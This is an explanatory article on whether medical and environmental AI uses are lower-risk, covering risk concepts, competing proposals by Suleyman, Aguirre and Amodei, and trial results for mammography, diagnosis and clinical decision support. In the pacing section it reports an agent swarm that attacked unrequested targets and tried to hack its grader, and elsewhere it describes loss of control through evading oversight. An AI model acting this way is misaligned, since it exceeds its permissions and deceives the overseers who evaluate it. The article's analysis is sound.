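# AI in health care and environmental work: are these lower-risk uses, and what makes a use of AI safe or dangerous?

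## What does it mean to call a use of AI low-risk?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, flag patients whose condition may be worsening and draft paperwork. Weather services use it to forecast floods, and conservation groups use it to track deforestation and count animals. Most of these programs learn from data, whereas older software followed rules written by engineers. Because these uses have good aims, some writers on AI policy propose them as a safer focus than building ever more general systems. Legislators, meanwhile, have classified many medical and infrastructure uses as high-risk. Whether the two positions conflict depends on what "risk" means and whether it is judged for a whole field or for a single product.

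### Fields, applications and systems

Health care is a domain, a field of use that contains many jobs for AI. An application is one AI system doing one job in one setting, with stated authority to act. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed, provides a standard usage of "system". A model is the program that turns inputs into outputs, and a system is one or more models plus the parts that make them usable, such as a chat window.

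A single hospital can use AI for tasks with very different levels of risk. Drafting a letter is one of the less risky ones. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a 16-week trial in a Dutch-speaking setting, in which 100 clinicians sent 919 messages to patients and could start each one from an AI draft or a blank page. They chose the draft 58% of the time, and in more than half of those cases they kept no more than a tenth of its wording. One draft told a patient who had had norovirus to wait three weeks before sending in a stool sample. The clinician changed the wait to four weeks and added what would happen if the result came back high. Even a letter can contain a medical error, but here a clinician rewrote the text before the patient saw it.

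Setting a drug dose is riskier. Some software reads a diabetic patient's glucose monitor and adjusts the background supply of insulin by itself. Too much insulin can kill, and nobody corrects the dose before it reaches the patient.

Medical regulators already distinguish between uses of the same product. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) brings together regulators from different countries to agree on common terms. Its *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) treats two identical products with different contexts of use as two distinct devices. One of its examples is software that relieves pain. Cancer patients might use it alongside their prescribed medication, so they would still have the medication if the software failed. Arthritis patients who cannot take other pain relief would have no alternative, so the risk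 could be higher for them even though the software's purpose is the same.

The risk in the insulin example also depends on autonomy, meaning how much a system does without a person approving each step. IMDRF describes a spectrum. At one end, a clinician weighs the software's output before deciding. Further along, the software acts while a person watches and can stop it, or it handles some cases alone and refers the rest, for example by clearing normal findings and sending abnormal ones to a doctor. At the other end, its output affects treatment without anyone intervening.

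An AI system's breadth, meaning the range of tasks it can do, is separate from its autonomy. Narrow AI does one task or a few very similar ones, such as classifying animal species in photographs. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and companies build specialised products on top of it. A narrow system such as an insulin controller can be highly autonomous, while a general-purpose model that drafts letters for a doctor to approve has little autonomy.

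### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", though the words mean much the same in everyday speech. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference with an ocean crossing. The ocean is the same hazard for a rowboat and a liner, but the risk of crossing is great in the rowboat and small in the liner, because the liner acts as a safeguard. More safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. Knowledge is also a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is in less danger from it.

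For AI, a hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a missed tumour or a false flood forecast. Harm is the injury or damage itself. Severity is how bad the harm is, which device makers often grade from negligible to catastrophic, and probability is how likely it is. Risk combines severity and probability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from an international standard for product safety and concludes that a model's capabilities are a source of risk but do not measure it. A high score on a chemistry test doesn't show who will use the model, for what purpose, or what obstacles they would face.

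Anyone assessing risk has to choose which harms to count. The international standard for medical device risk management defines harm as damage to people's health, property or the environment. IMDRF narrows this to people's health, so that regulators give priority to the changes that matter most for patients. That is sensible for a device regulator, but an analyst who applied the narrower definition to a dam controller or a fishing quota would leave out much of what could go wrong.

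Probability is harder to estimate than severity. According to IMDRF, experts have no agreed method for estimating how often software will fail, and it can help to set that probability to 1. The analyst then assumes that the program will give a wrong answer at some point and asks who would see it, whether they would notice the error, and how soon the patient would be harmed.

The risk of using AI also has to be compared with the risk of not using it. Radiologists miss some tumours without AI, and regions without a flood model still flood. An AI application can be dangerous and still be safer than the practice it replaces. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the danger a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

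### Accidents, misuse and loss of control

AI can cause harm in three ways, and a judgement of "low-risk" may cover only one of them.

In an accident, nobody wants the harm and the system simply gets something wrong. The scan reader misses a tumour, or the flood model raises no alarm. In deliberate misuse the system works as built and a person turns it to a harmful end, for instance by asking a model that knows chemistry for help with a poison. Loss of control means that one or more capable systems operate outside anyone's control, and that people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. Bengio and colleagues class this last case as a kind of malfunction, next to ordinary unreliability. It is worth keeping separate, because in an ordinary accident the system is not good enough at its job, whereas loss of control requires a system good enough at planning and at evading oversight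 to defeat the people trying to stop it. (They also list systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market, which come from how society changes around AI more than from any one application.)

Experts disagree sharply about loss of control over AI. Some consider it implausible because they think systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think even human extinction is plausible. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require a system that has the necessary abilities, tends to use them against people's intentions, and is deployed where it can do damage. The third condition depends on how critical the setting is (a power grid, for example), what channels the system has to the outside world, and what it has permission to do. Hospitals and grid operators decide much of this themselves.

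The same ability can cause harm by any of the three routes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists skills such as deception, cyber-offence and weapons design under the heading "dangerous capabilities". These skills could cause mass harm if malicious people use them, if a system's goals conflict with human ones, or if the system fails.

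The term "low-risk" is incomplete unless the speaker says which route to harm it refers to, and most talk of low-risk AI leaves out at least one route. A device regulator calls the insulin controller high-risk because it could cause a serious accident or a hacker could tamper with the pump. Someone worried about loss of control calls it low-risk because it does one thing for one patient and could not plan an escape even if it malfunctioned. These judgments do not contradict each other, because they concern different routes to harm. Similarly, when a general-purpose agent with wide access to a hospital's computers manages its appointments, the usual accidents are double bookings. But the agent's abilities and permissions go well beyond scheduling, and an assessment that counted only double bookings would miss that.

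### Two systems with the same average

Even within one route to harm, a single figure for risk can mislead. Consider two invented systems.

System A reads 100,000 scans a year and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 1,000 errors. Human reviewers catch 90% of these, and the remaining 100 reach patients one at a time over the year. System B controls something that many people depend on at once, and each year there is a 0.1% chance of one failure that affects 100,000 people. System B therefore harms an average of 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 people a year, the same as System A.

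If System A's errors are independent of each other, its yearly total has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) of about 10. System B's standard deviation is about 3,160.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people affected per year | 100 | 100 |
| A typical year | 80 to 120 | 0 |
| Chance of a year in which nobody is affected | practically none | 99.9% |
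| Chance of a year in which more than 1,000 are affected | practically none | 0.1% |

Only System B can cause a disaster. The risk of rare, very large harms is called tail risk, and an average can hide it completely. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence, and preferred to say probability *and* consequence. They defined a risk as a full list of scenarios, each with its own probability and damage. From that list one can draw a curve showing the chance of reaching each level of damage. System A's curve starts near certainty and drops to almost nothing a little past 100 people, while System B's stays at 0.1% up to 100,000.

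The difference between the two systems matters even if their average harm is the same, though a planner who counts only expected harm would be indifferent. A health service can look after 100 injured people over a year but not 100,000 at once. System A's operators can also learn from its errors each month, while System B's operators have no errors to learn from until the catastrophe happens. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that insurers must hold much more capital when losses are more variable, even if the average loss is the same. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points to nuclear regulators, who insist on several layers of protection rather than judging a plant by its expected outcome.

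But over a century, System A would almost certainly hurt about 10,000 people, while System B would have a 90% chance of hurting no one. Which is worse depends on how much weight one gives to steady harm compared with a small chance of catastrophe.

System A's figures also depend on conditions that may not last. The first is that new scans keep resembling the ones it was trained on. A new scanner or a different group of patients can make the scans differ from the training data, which is called distribution shift. If this raised the error rate from 1% to 3%, 300 people a year would be affected instead of 100.

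The other condition is that the reviewers catch 90% of the errors. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it, makes this less likely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. If System A's reviewers caught only 45.5% or 19.8% of errors, about 545 or 802 people a year would be affected. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because the experiment used a simulated product with an error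 rate far above 1%. Still, a hospital that relies on human review as its main safeguard would do well to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

A hospital can measure System A's error rate by auditing a few thousand scans and counting the mistakes. Kaplan and Garrick call this kind of number a frequency, and distinguish it from a probability, which is a degree of belief. System B's 0.1% is a probability in this sense, because the failure it describes has not yet happened. For catastrophic AI risks, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), experts dispute both the numbers and which scenarios they should apply to. Ten years without a failure would do little to show whether System B's figure is right. If its true chance of failure is 0.1% a year, it has a 99% chance of getting through those years without incident. If the true chance is 1% a year, it still has about a 90%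 chance.

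## Why are health care and the environment proposed as safer places to use AI?

Several well-known proposals to focus AI on problems such as disease and clean energy come from people who worry mainly about losing control of AI. They accept that a medical program will sometimes make mistakes, but they think people can get most of AI's benefits without building systems capable enough to escape human control.

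### Suleyman's domain-specific superintelligence

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a new Microsoft research team and explained what kind of AI it would build. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human performance. The version much of the industry envisions could also learn how to learn, so it would probably keep improving itself. Its makers would have to contain it, meaning secure and control it, and align it, meaning make it care enough about humans not to harm them. Because the system would keep changing, every company and government that built one would have to keep doing both forever. Suleyman wrote that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met could say how to guarantee this.

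Suleyman's alternative, "humanist superintelligence", starts from particular social problems and limits AI's autonomy. Medicine is his main example. He expects expert-level AI diagnosis across the full range of illness within a few years, along with AI that plans and predicts in working hospitals. He pictures separate systems, each built for one domain, and argues that this approach therefore poses "less severe alignment or containment challenges". He doesn't explain why, but presumably it is because a system that only diagnoses has few ways to act on the world, and its developers have a limited range of behaviour to check. His evidence is a Microsoft system that solved difficult published cases far more often than doctors did, which suggests that such a system would be useful but gives little indication of how hard it would be to contain.

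Suleyman also gives clean energy as an example. He predicts that renewable power and storage will be cheap and abundant before 2040, and that AI will help design batteries and carbon-negative materials, run electricity grids more efficiently and make fusion work.

The remaining example is an AI companion for everyone, which would help people learn, get things done and feel supported. A companion that helps with whatever its user brings up needs roughly the breadth of a general-purpose chatbot, and it would also know its user intimately. Yet Suleyman calls companions an example of "domain-specific breakthroughs" in a shorter version of the argument, reprinted by Business & Finance. He seems to use "domain-specific" both for systems with a definite purpose and for systems with a small range of tasks, but only the small range makes a system easier to contain. Michael Davis, a research fellow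 writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), pointed to a similar tension between Suleyman's promise to restrict superintelligence to particular domains and his later prediction that AI would soon perform at human level on most professional tasks.

Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Suleyman was willing to give up some capability so that people can direct models in language they understand. Microsoft's draft code of conduct of September 2026 takes a similar approach. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, the company's models must not resist shutdown, expand their own goals or hide their reasoning, and they must fail at a task rather than break a rule. These rules apply whatever field a model works in, so Microsoft is not relying only on restricting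 AI to particular domains.

Microsoft also had commercial reasons. According to Fortune (2025), an earlier agreement with OpenAI had barred Microsoft from pursuing its own research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Suleyman describes as AI that matches people at all tasks. The agreement had also capped the size of the models Microsoft could train. Microsoft formed the new team after those limits were lifted. Albergotti added that Microsoft's business customers would be happy with average intelligence as long as it was extremely reliable. None of this counts against the argument, but it explains why a company might want control for reasons other than safety.

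Suleyman is less clear about how much safety he expects. In one passage he presents the approach as a way to get the gains of science without the "uncontrollable risks", but near the end he hopes only that it can avoid some of the risks. He also concedes that developers of less safe systems might move faster, and that companies and governments would have to coordinate to prevent this.

### Aguirre's Tool AI

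The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would restrict development much more. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised March 2025) proposes that humanity not build AGI or superintelligence, at least for now, and that a cap on the computing power that goes into AI be one way to prevent it. He would keep Tool AI, his term for AI that stays under human control because it does not combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

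In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that the world should give its biologists, chemists and medical scientists powerful tools. He says it already has millions of talented researchers and doesn't need a data centre full of digital geniuses. He notes that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train the language model GPT-4. If he is right that scientific tools of this kind take so little computation to train, a cap on computation low enough to prevent superintelligence would still be far above what they need.

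The tools he would allow also include general systems at roughly human level, and composite systems in which several AI components and ordinary software work together in ways that people can follow. He also suggests that a developer might spend half of a computing budget on general training and the other half on making the model exceptionally good at a few tasks. The general training would help with unusual cases, which narrow systems often get wrong. His example is driving, which looks like a narrow task but requires a great deal of knowledge about the world to do safely.

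Aguirre accepts that tools can injure people, as a chainsaw can, but he argues that a chainsaw is not dangerous by nature in the way a pet tiger is. He would have people make the important decisions and would require a guarantee for any part of a system that acted autonomously. The guarantee would consist of a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always switch the program off. When he wrote, such proofs were practical only for short programs and simple properties.

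Aguirre's environmental example differs from Suleyman's. He treats climate change, like antibiotic resistance, as mainly a coordination problem, in which nearly everyone would be better off if all acted but nobody can act first without losing out. AI could help by modelling the parties' incentives and finding agreements they would keep. An invention such as a cheaper battery would make clean power more attractive, but on this view the harder task is getting countries to act together.

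Aguirre grants that the proposal would delay cures for all diseases and calls this "a real cost". He accepts it because new treatments would be of little use if AI set off a global war or the collapse of society. On whether people can manage even the tools, he says "maybe", and only for systems about as powerful as the best ones of early 2025. AI companies have since built much more capable models, so his answer doesn't cover a medical tool that runs on one of them.

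### What the case assumes

The case for health care and the environment as safer places to use AI rests on five premises, though neither Suleyman nor Aguirre sets them out as a list. The benefits are large, the system's capability stays restricted, people can measure its results, professionals already oversee the work, and few people want to make the system fail or use it to cause harm.

Large benefits can make a risk worth taking, but they don't reduce it. AI can deliver those benefits only if the field is short of something AI can supply, such as expert diagnosis or accurate forecasts. A better diagnosis doesn't help a patient whose clinic has no drugs to treat them. Restricted systems also have to be able to provide the benefits, because otherwise large benefits become a reason to build unrestricted ones.

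To prevent loss of control, the system would have to lack the abilities it would need to do serious damage outside its field, or have controls that reliably prevent it from using them. A program that only reads X-rays can't write a computer virus because it never learned how, while a general-purpose model that a hospital has told to discuss only medicine may be able to write one and simply have instructions not to. The restriction would also have to hold as the system improves, so engineers would need a way to build a better medical system without adding broad reasoning, long-range planning or wider access to other computers.

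Medicine and environmental work look measurable because people can often check an AI system's output against what happens. A biopsy can confirm a tumour, and a flood forecast can be compared with what the river does. These checks protect people only if results come soon enough and often enough to correct the system before it does much harm, and it can take decades to learn whether a forest planted to store carbon has done so. The measure also has to match what people care about, since a program may find more tumours without helping patients live longer.

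Hospitals have licensed doctors and device regulators to provide oversight, and power and water systems have engineers and inspectors. Suleyman considers such institutions important. Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of ‘Rights’* reported in September 2026 on an interview in which he defended regulation, arguing that standards bodies have thought carefully about everything people now trust. For such oversight to work for AI, the overseers need enough time and knowledge to notice a wrong output and enough authority to overrule it. Superintelligence would make the knowledge requirement hard to meet, since a system far better than any doctor will sometimes be right for reasons that no doctor can check.

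One reason, usually left unstated, is that AI in these fields has few adversaries. Fraudsters study bank software to beat it, and an army's opponents adapt to its weapons, but tumours and storms do not deliberately deceive anyone. This makes medical and environmental AI safer only if few people stand to gain from fooling or sabotaging it, and if its knowledge is of little use to attackers or its owners control who can use it. Aguirre himself describes how this could fail. Someone who wants a chemical weapon today has to find a team of chemists and persuade them to help, but a sufficiently capable AI tool could replace the team.

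Measurement and oversight reduce accidents, restricted capability prevents loss of control, and a lack of adversaries limits misuse. A field can have only some of these protections.

Restricting an AI system to make it safer can also limit its benefits. If curing a disease takes reasoning across chemistry, statistics, engineering and clinical practice, a system restricted enough to be safe may not be able to cure it. People who want more general AI start their argument from this problem.

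### Cures as a reason to build general AI faster

The rival argument is that if superintelligent AI can cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is in effect letting people die. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the technology industry, stated this argument before questioning it. A manifesto from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted by Albergotti, calls preventable deaths from delayed AI "a form of murder".

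The most detailed version is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, a former biologist who is chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei based his hopes for medicine on what he called "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to use a computer and the internet as a remote worker would. This is almost the opposite of Suleyman's series of domain-specific systems. Amodei did not expect instant cures, because he thought even a "country of geniuses" would have to wait for experiments on living things and for people to build hardware. But he also thought it implausible that these limits would leave better-than-human intelligence with very little to add.

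Anyone who shares Suleyman's hopes for fusion and cheap storage can make a similar argument about the climate, that delaying AI delays clean power and each year of waiting adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. But AI also uses electricity, which is a complication the medical argument lacks. Suleyman cites an estimate that electricity consumption will rise 34% through 2050 and attributes a good part of the increase to data centres. If Aguirre is right that coordination is the main obstacle, more inventions will not remove it.

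In January 2026, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. By September, he wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still held that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, but gave two reasons for taking longer. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

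In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits. He asks for a slower pace, with time for companies to align their models and for outside evaluators to check them. So he still wants general AI to cure disease, and unlike Aguirre, he would not stop short of developing it.

Other heads of AI companies agreed with the September essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we need to pace the frontier", according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were also supportive, but that President Trump refused and China responded with hostility.

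Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants more caution, objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts that careful work can make the risks very small without really arguing for it. This matters because the promise of cures supports building general AI only if somebody can build it safely. Some members of Congress want to ban superintelligent AI outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

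Emilia Javorsky, a physician at Aguirre's Future of Life Institute, disputes the medical claim. In *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, she argues that the complexity of biology, poor data and badly designed incentives hold back cancer research more than a lack of intelligence does. She sees realistic uses for AI in drug development, in clinical trials and in cutting medical bureaucracy. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, a forum post about the deaths that slowing AI would cause, similarly points out that scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine very quickly, and that most of the wait was for human trials, manufacturing and distribution. If this is right, slowing general AI would delay fewer cures than Amodei fears. But the same point also weakens Suleyman's case, because a medical superintelligence would have to wait for the same trials.

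### What a delay costs and what it buys

The case against delay is strongest when we consider individual patients. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Aguirre argues that we lose little by waiting compared with rushing, since almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits once AI is safe, while a catastrophe could end everything. "Almost everyone" is fair for a short wait, but about 60 million people die each year, so about 1.2 billion would die during a twenty-year wait. AI would not have saved all of them, but those it could have saved would not benefit from a later cure.

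The case for delaying general AI is that a late cure still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards, whereas the loss of civilisation would be permanent. In the meantime, doctors and researchers can still use other tools to find drugs and read scans, so delay would forgo only the extra benefit of general AI.

As a rough calculation, suppose that general AI would save 10 million lives a year, about as many as cancer now takes, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. Let *T* be the length of the delay in years and *s* the share of those 10 million lives that restricted tools would save anyway. Then 10 million × *T* × (1 − *s*) people would die because of the delay. To save as many lives, the delay would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by that number divided by 8 billion.

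| Length of delay | Reduction needed if tools save none of these lives | Reduction needed if tools save half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.25 percentage points | 0.125 percentage points |
| 20 years | 2.5 percentage points | 1.25 percentage points |

By this calculation, someone who thinks two years of safety research would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4.5% should accept a two-year delay, but someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should refuse it even if the research would eliminate the risk. The calculation uses invented inputs and counts only people alive today. If the catastrophe were extinction, including future generations would greatly strengthen the case for delay.

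The calculation also assumes that the time does some good. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He believes they can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. A longer delay is harder to justify on these grounds, unless research keeps producing results or, as Aguirre proposes, developers wait until they can guarantee safety.

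A delay also adds little safety if only some developers observe it. Patients would wait longer for cures while a less careful company or country built the dangerous system anyway. Suleyman concedes this collective action problem, and it was Amodei's reason in January for not slowing down. Amodei now wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips, so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead.

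## How has AI performed in health care, and how has it harmed patients?

Suleyman and Amodei argue mainly from what AI might one day do for patients, but hospitals have used it long enough for researchers to measure some of its effects. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign people by chance to care with or without AI, so that a later difference in their health is probably due to the AI. Much medical AI has been tested only on stored cases whose answers the testers already know. A high score on such a test helps a patient only if someone sees the right answer in time and acts on it.

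### Reading mammograms

Swedish clinics screen healthy women for breast cancer, and two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening supported by an AI program called Transpara. The program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots on the image. At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram, and the program could not clear a woman on its own.

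In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) counted what each kind of screening found.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled women who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
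| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers per woman screened, raised almost the same number of false alarms, and did 44% fewer readings.

Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. A woman who learns of one may have surgery she did not need. Of the 76 additional cancers in the AI group, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. About half of those 23 were high-grade, the type more likely to become dangerous. The other 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, the stage at which treatment works best.

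A better test of benefit is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. These are tumours that the radiologists missed or that grew quickly. If AI helps radiologists catch dangerous tumours early, there should be fewer interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI, a difference of 12%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could explain the difference.

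The researchers designed the trial to test whether screening with AI was at most 20% worse. It narrowly met that standard, since the upper end of the confidence interval was 18% worse. The trial supports using AI to save radiologists' time without a large loss of safety. It doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers, and it did not measure deaths.

Gommers and colleagues also reported that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. The higher sensitivity isn't clear proof of benefit, because it depends on how many cancers there were to find. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards (about 82 with AI and 93 without). Double reading would presumably have found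 many of the remaining extra cancers at a later screening, and some might never have caused trouble. Longer follow-up could show how many were of each kind.

All of this concerns one program at four sites in southwest Sweden, and distribution shift could change the results elsewhere.

### Diagnosing difficult cases

A diagnostic system has more influence over a patient's care than a program that sorts mammograms, because it decides what to ask, which tests to order and what the illness is. Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) does all three. Suleyman's evidence came from an earlier version of this system. It uses a language model to play a panel of doctors. The panel starts with a short description of the patient and debates possible illnesses. It then asks a question or orders a test, and revises its list of illnesses when the result arrives. Another program holds the case file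 and supplies the answers.

Microsoft's researchers tested the company's AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 records of emergency patients admitted to a hospital, and published the results in *Science* in October 2026. According to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), the system diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases correctly, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors with reference materials and 22% for doctors without them. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%. According to estimates in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the tests the system ordered would have cost between a third and half as much as those the doctors chose.

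Most of this ability comes from the language model. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, with only a short prompt, solved 78.9% of the hard cases at an estimated $8,400 each. Microsoft's panel method added about four percentage points and cut the cost by about $3,000, but made no significant difference on the emergency cases. Inc. Russia reported that with the newer GPT-5.5, the panel raised accuracy on the hard cases from 72% to almost 87%, but the model scored about 85% on emergency cases with or without it.

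The comparison with doctors depends heavily on the test conditions. Each doctor worked alone, but a hospital would normally give such a case to specialists or a team, and the study included neither. The doctors' score also rose by 14 points when they could look things up.

The cases leave out much of medicine. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the emergency set included only patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and excluded those who went straight to intensive care. When the file did not contain an answer to a question, the program could make one up, where a real patient might have given a different or confused answer. Clinicians who reviewed 71 records from the larger collection behind the emergency set corrected the official diagnosis in 13 of them. If the other records have errors at a similar rate, the system was marked wrong for some correct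 answers and given credit for some incorrect ones.

The journal cases included no healthy people, so Microsoft's researchers acknowledged in 2025 that they did not know how often the system would raise false alarms, according to Today Headline's *Microsoft AI diagnoses complex medical cases with 85% accuracy, study finds*. A doctor in an ordinary clinic spends much of the day deciding that symptoms such as headaches are not signs of serious disease. A system tested only on rare diseases might order scans for everyone. Because the test used case files instead of live patients, nobody could measure whether the right diagnosis led to better treatment or a longer life.

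Other researchers have moved closer to real care. A team at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of 76 actual emergency patients, taken at several points between arrival and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). It gave a second opinion only on paper, so its errors could not reach the patients. Inc. Russia reported that in October 2026 Google and Beth Israel published a study in which Google's system AMIE took part in real urgent-care visits while doctors watched live. Microsoft also plans to test its system, MAI-DxO, at Beth Israel. Patients who agree will receive its recommendations alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare the recommendations with the doctors'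 decisions.

### Advising clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs a chain of clinics in Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during ordinary appointments and comment on the diagnosis and treatment. The officer can ignore the comments. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment.

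Early results were encouraging. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, Korom and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians with an AI decision-support tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. They estimated that the tool could prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial, which assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Experts judged that treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

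After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result reversed, with the odds of failure 23% lower in the AI group. The reversal probably reflects where the officers worked. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 of the trial's patients saw an officer without AI and only 90 saw one with it, while at Kawangware 24 saw an officer without AI and 329 saw one with it. If one clinic has sicker patients, the raw totals mix that difference with the effect of the tool. Even the adjusted result could be due to chance. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

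So the tool improved what clinicians wrote down but did not demonstrably improve patients' outcomes. An expert panel that reviewed 2,000 visits was more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had AI. But officers with AI prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about as appropriately as those without it, and were no better at diagnosing high blood pressure or malnutrition. Outcomes may not have improved measurably because most people who visit a clinic with a fever recover whatever the clinician does, and only 2% of treatments failed, which left little room for improvement. Penda also audits its clinicians, so a worse-run clinic might gain more.

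The officers also ignored much of the advice. The panel examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had issued a red alert, its most serious warning. It rated the tool's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision on whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases.

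Agweyu and colleagues found no serious injury that reviewers attributed to the tool, but warned that the trial was too small to detect rare ones. By a standard rule of thumb, if an event does not occur in *n* patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 4,693 patients, that is roughly 1 in 1,600. The tool cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents.

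### Advising the public

A patient who asks a chatbot about symptoms at home has no clinician to check the reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

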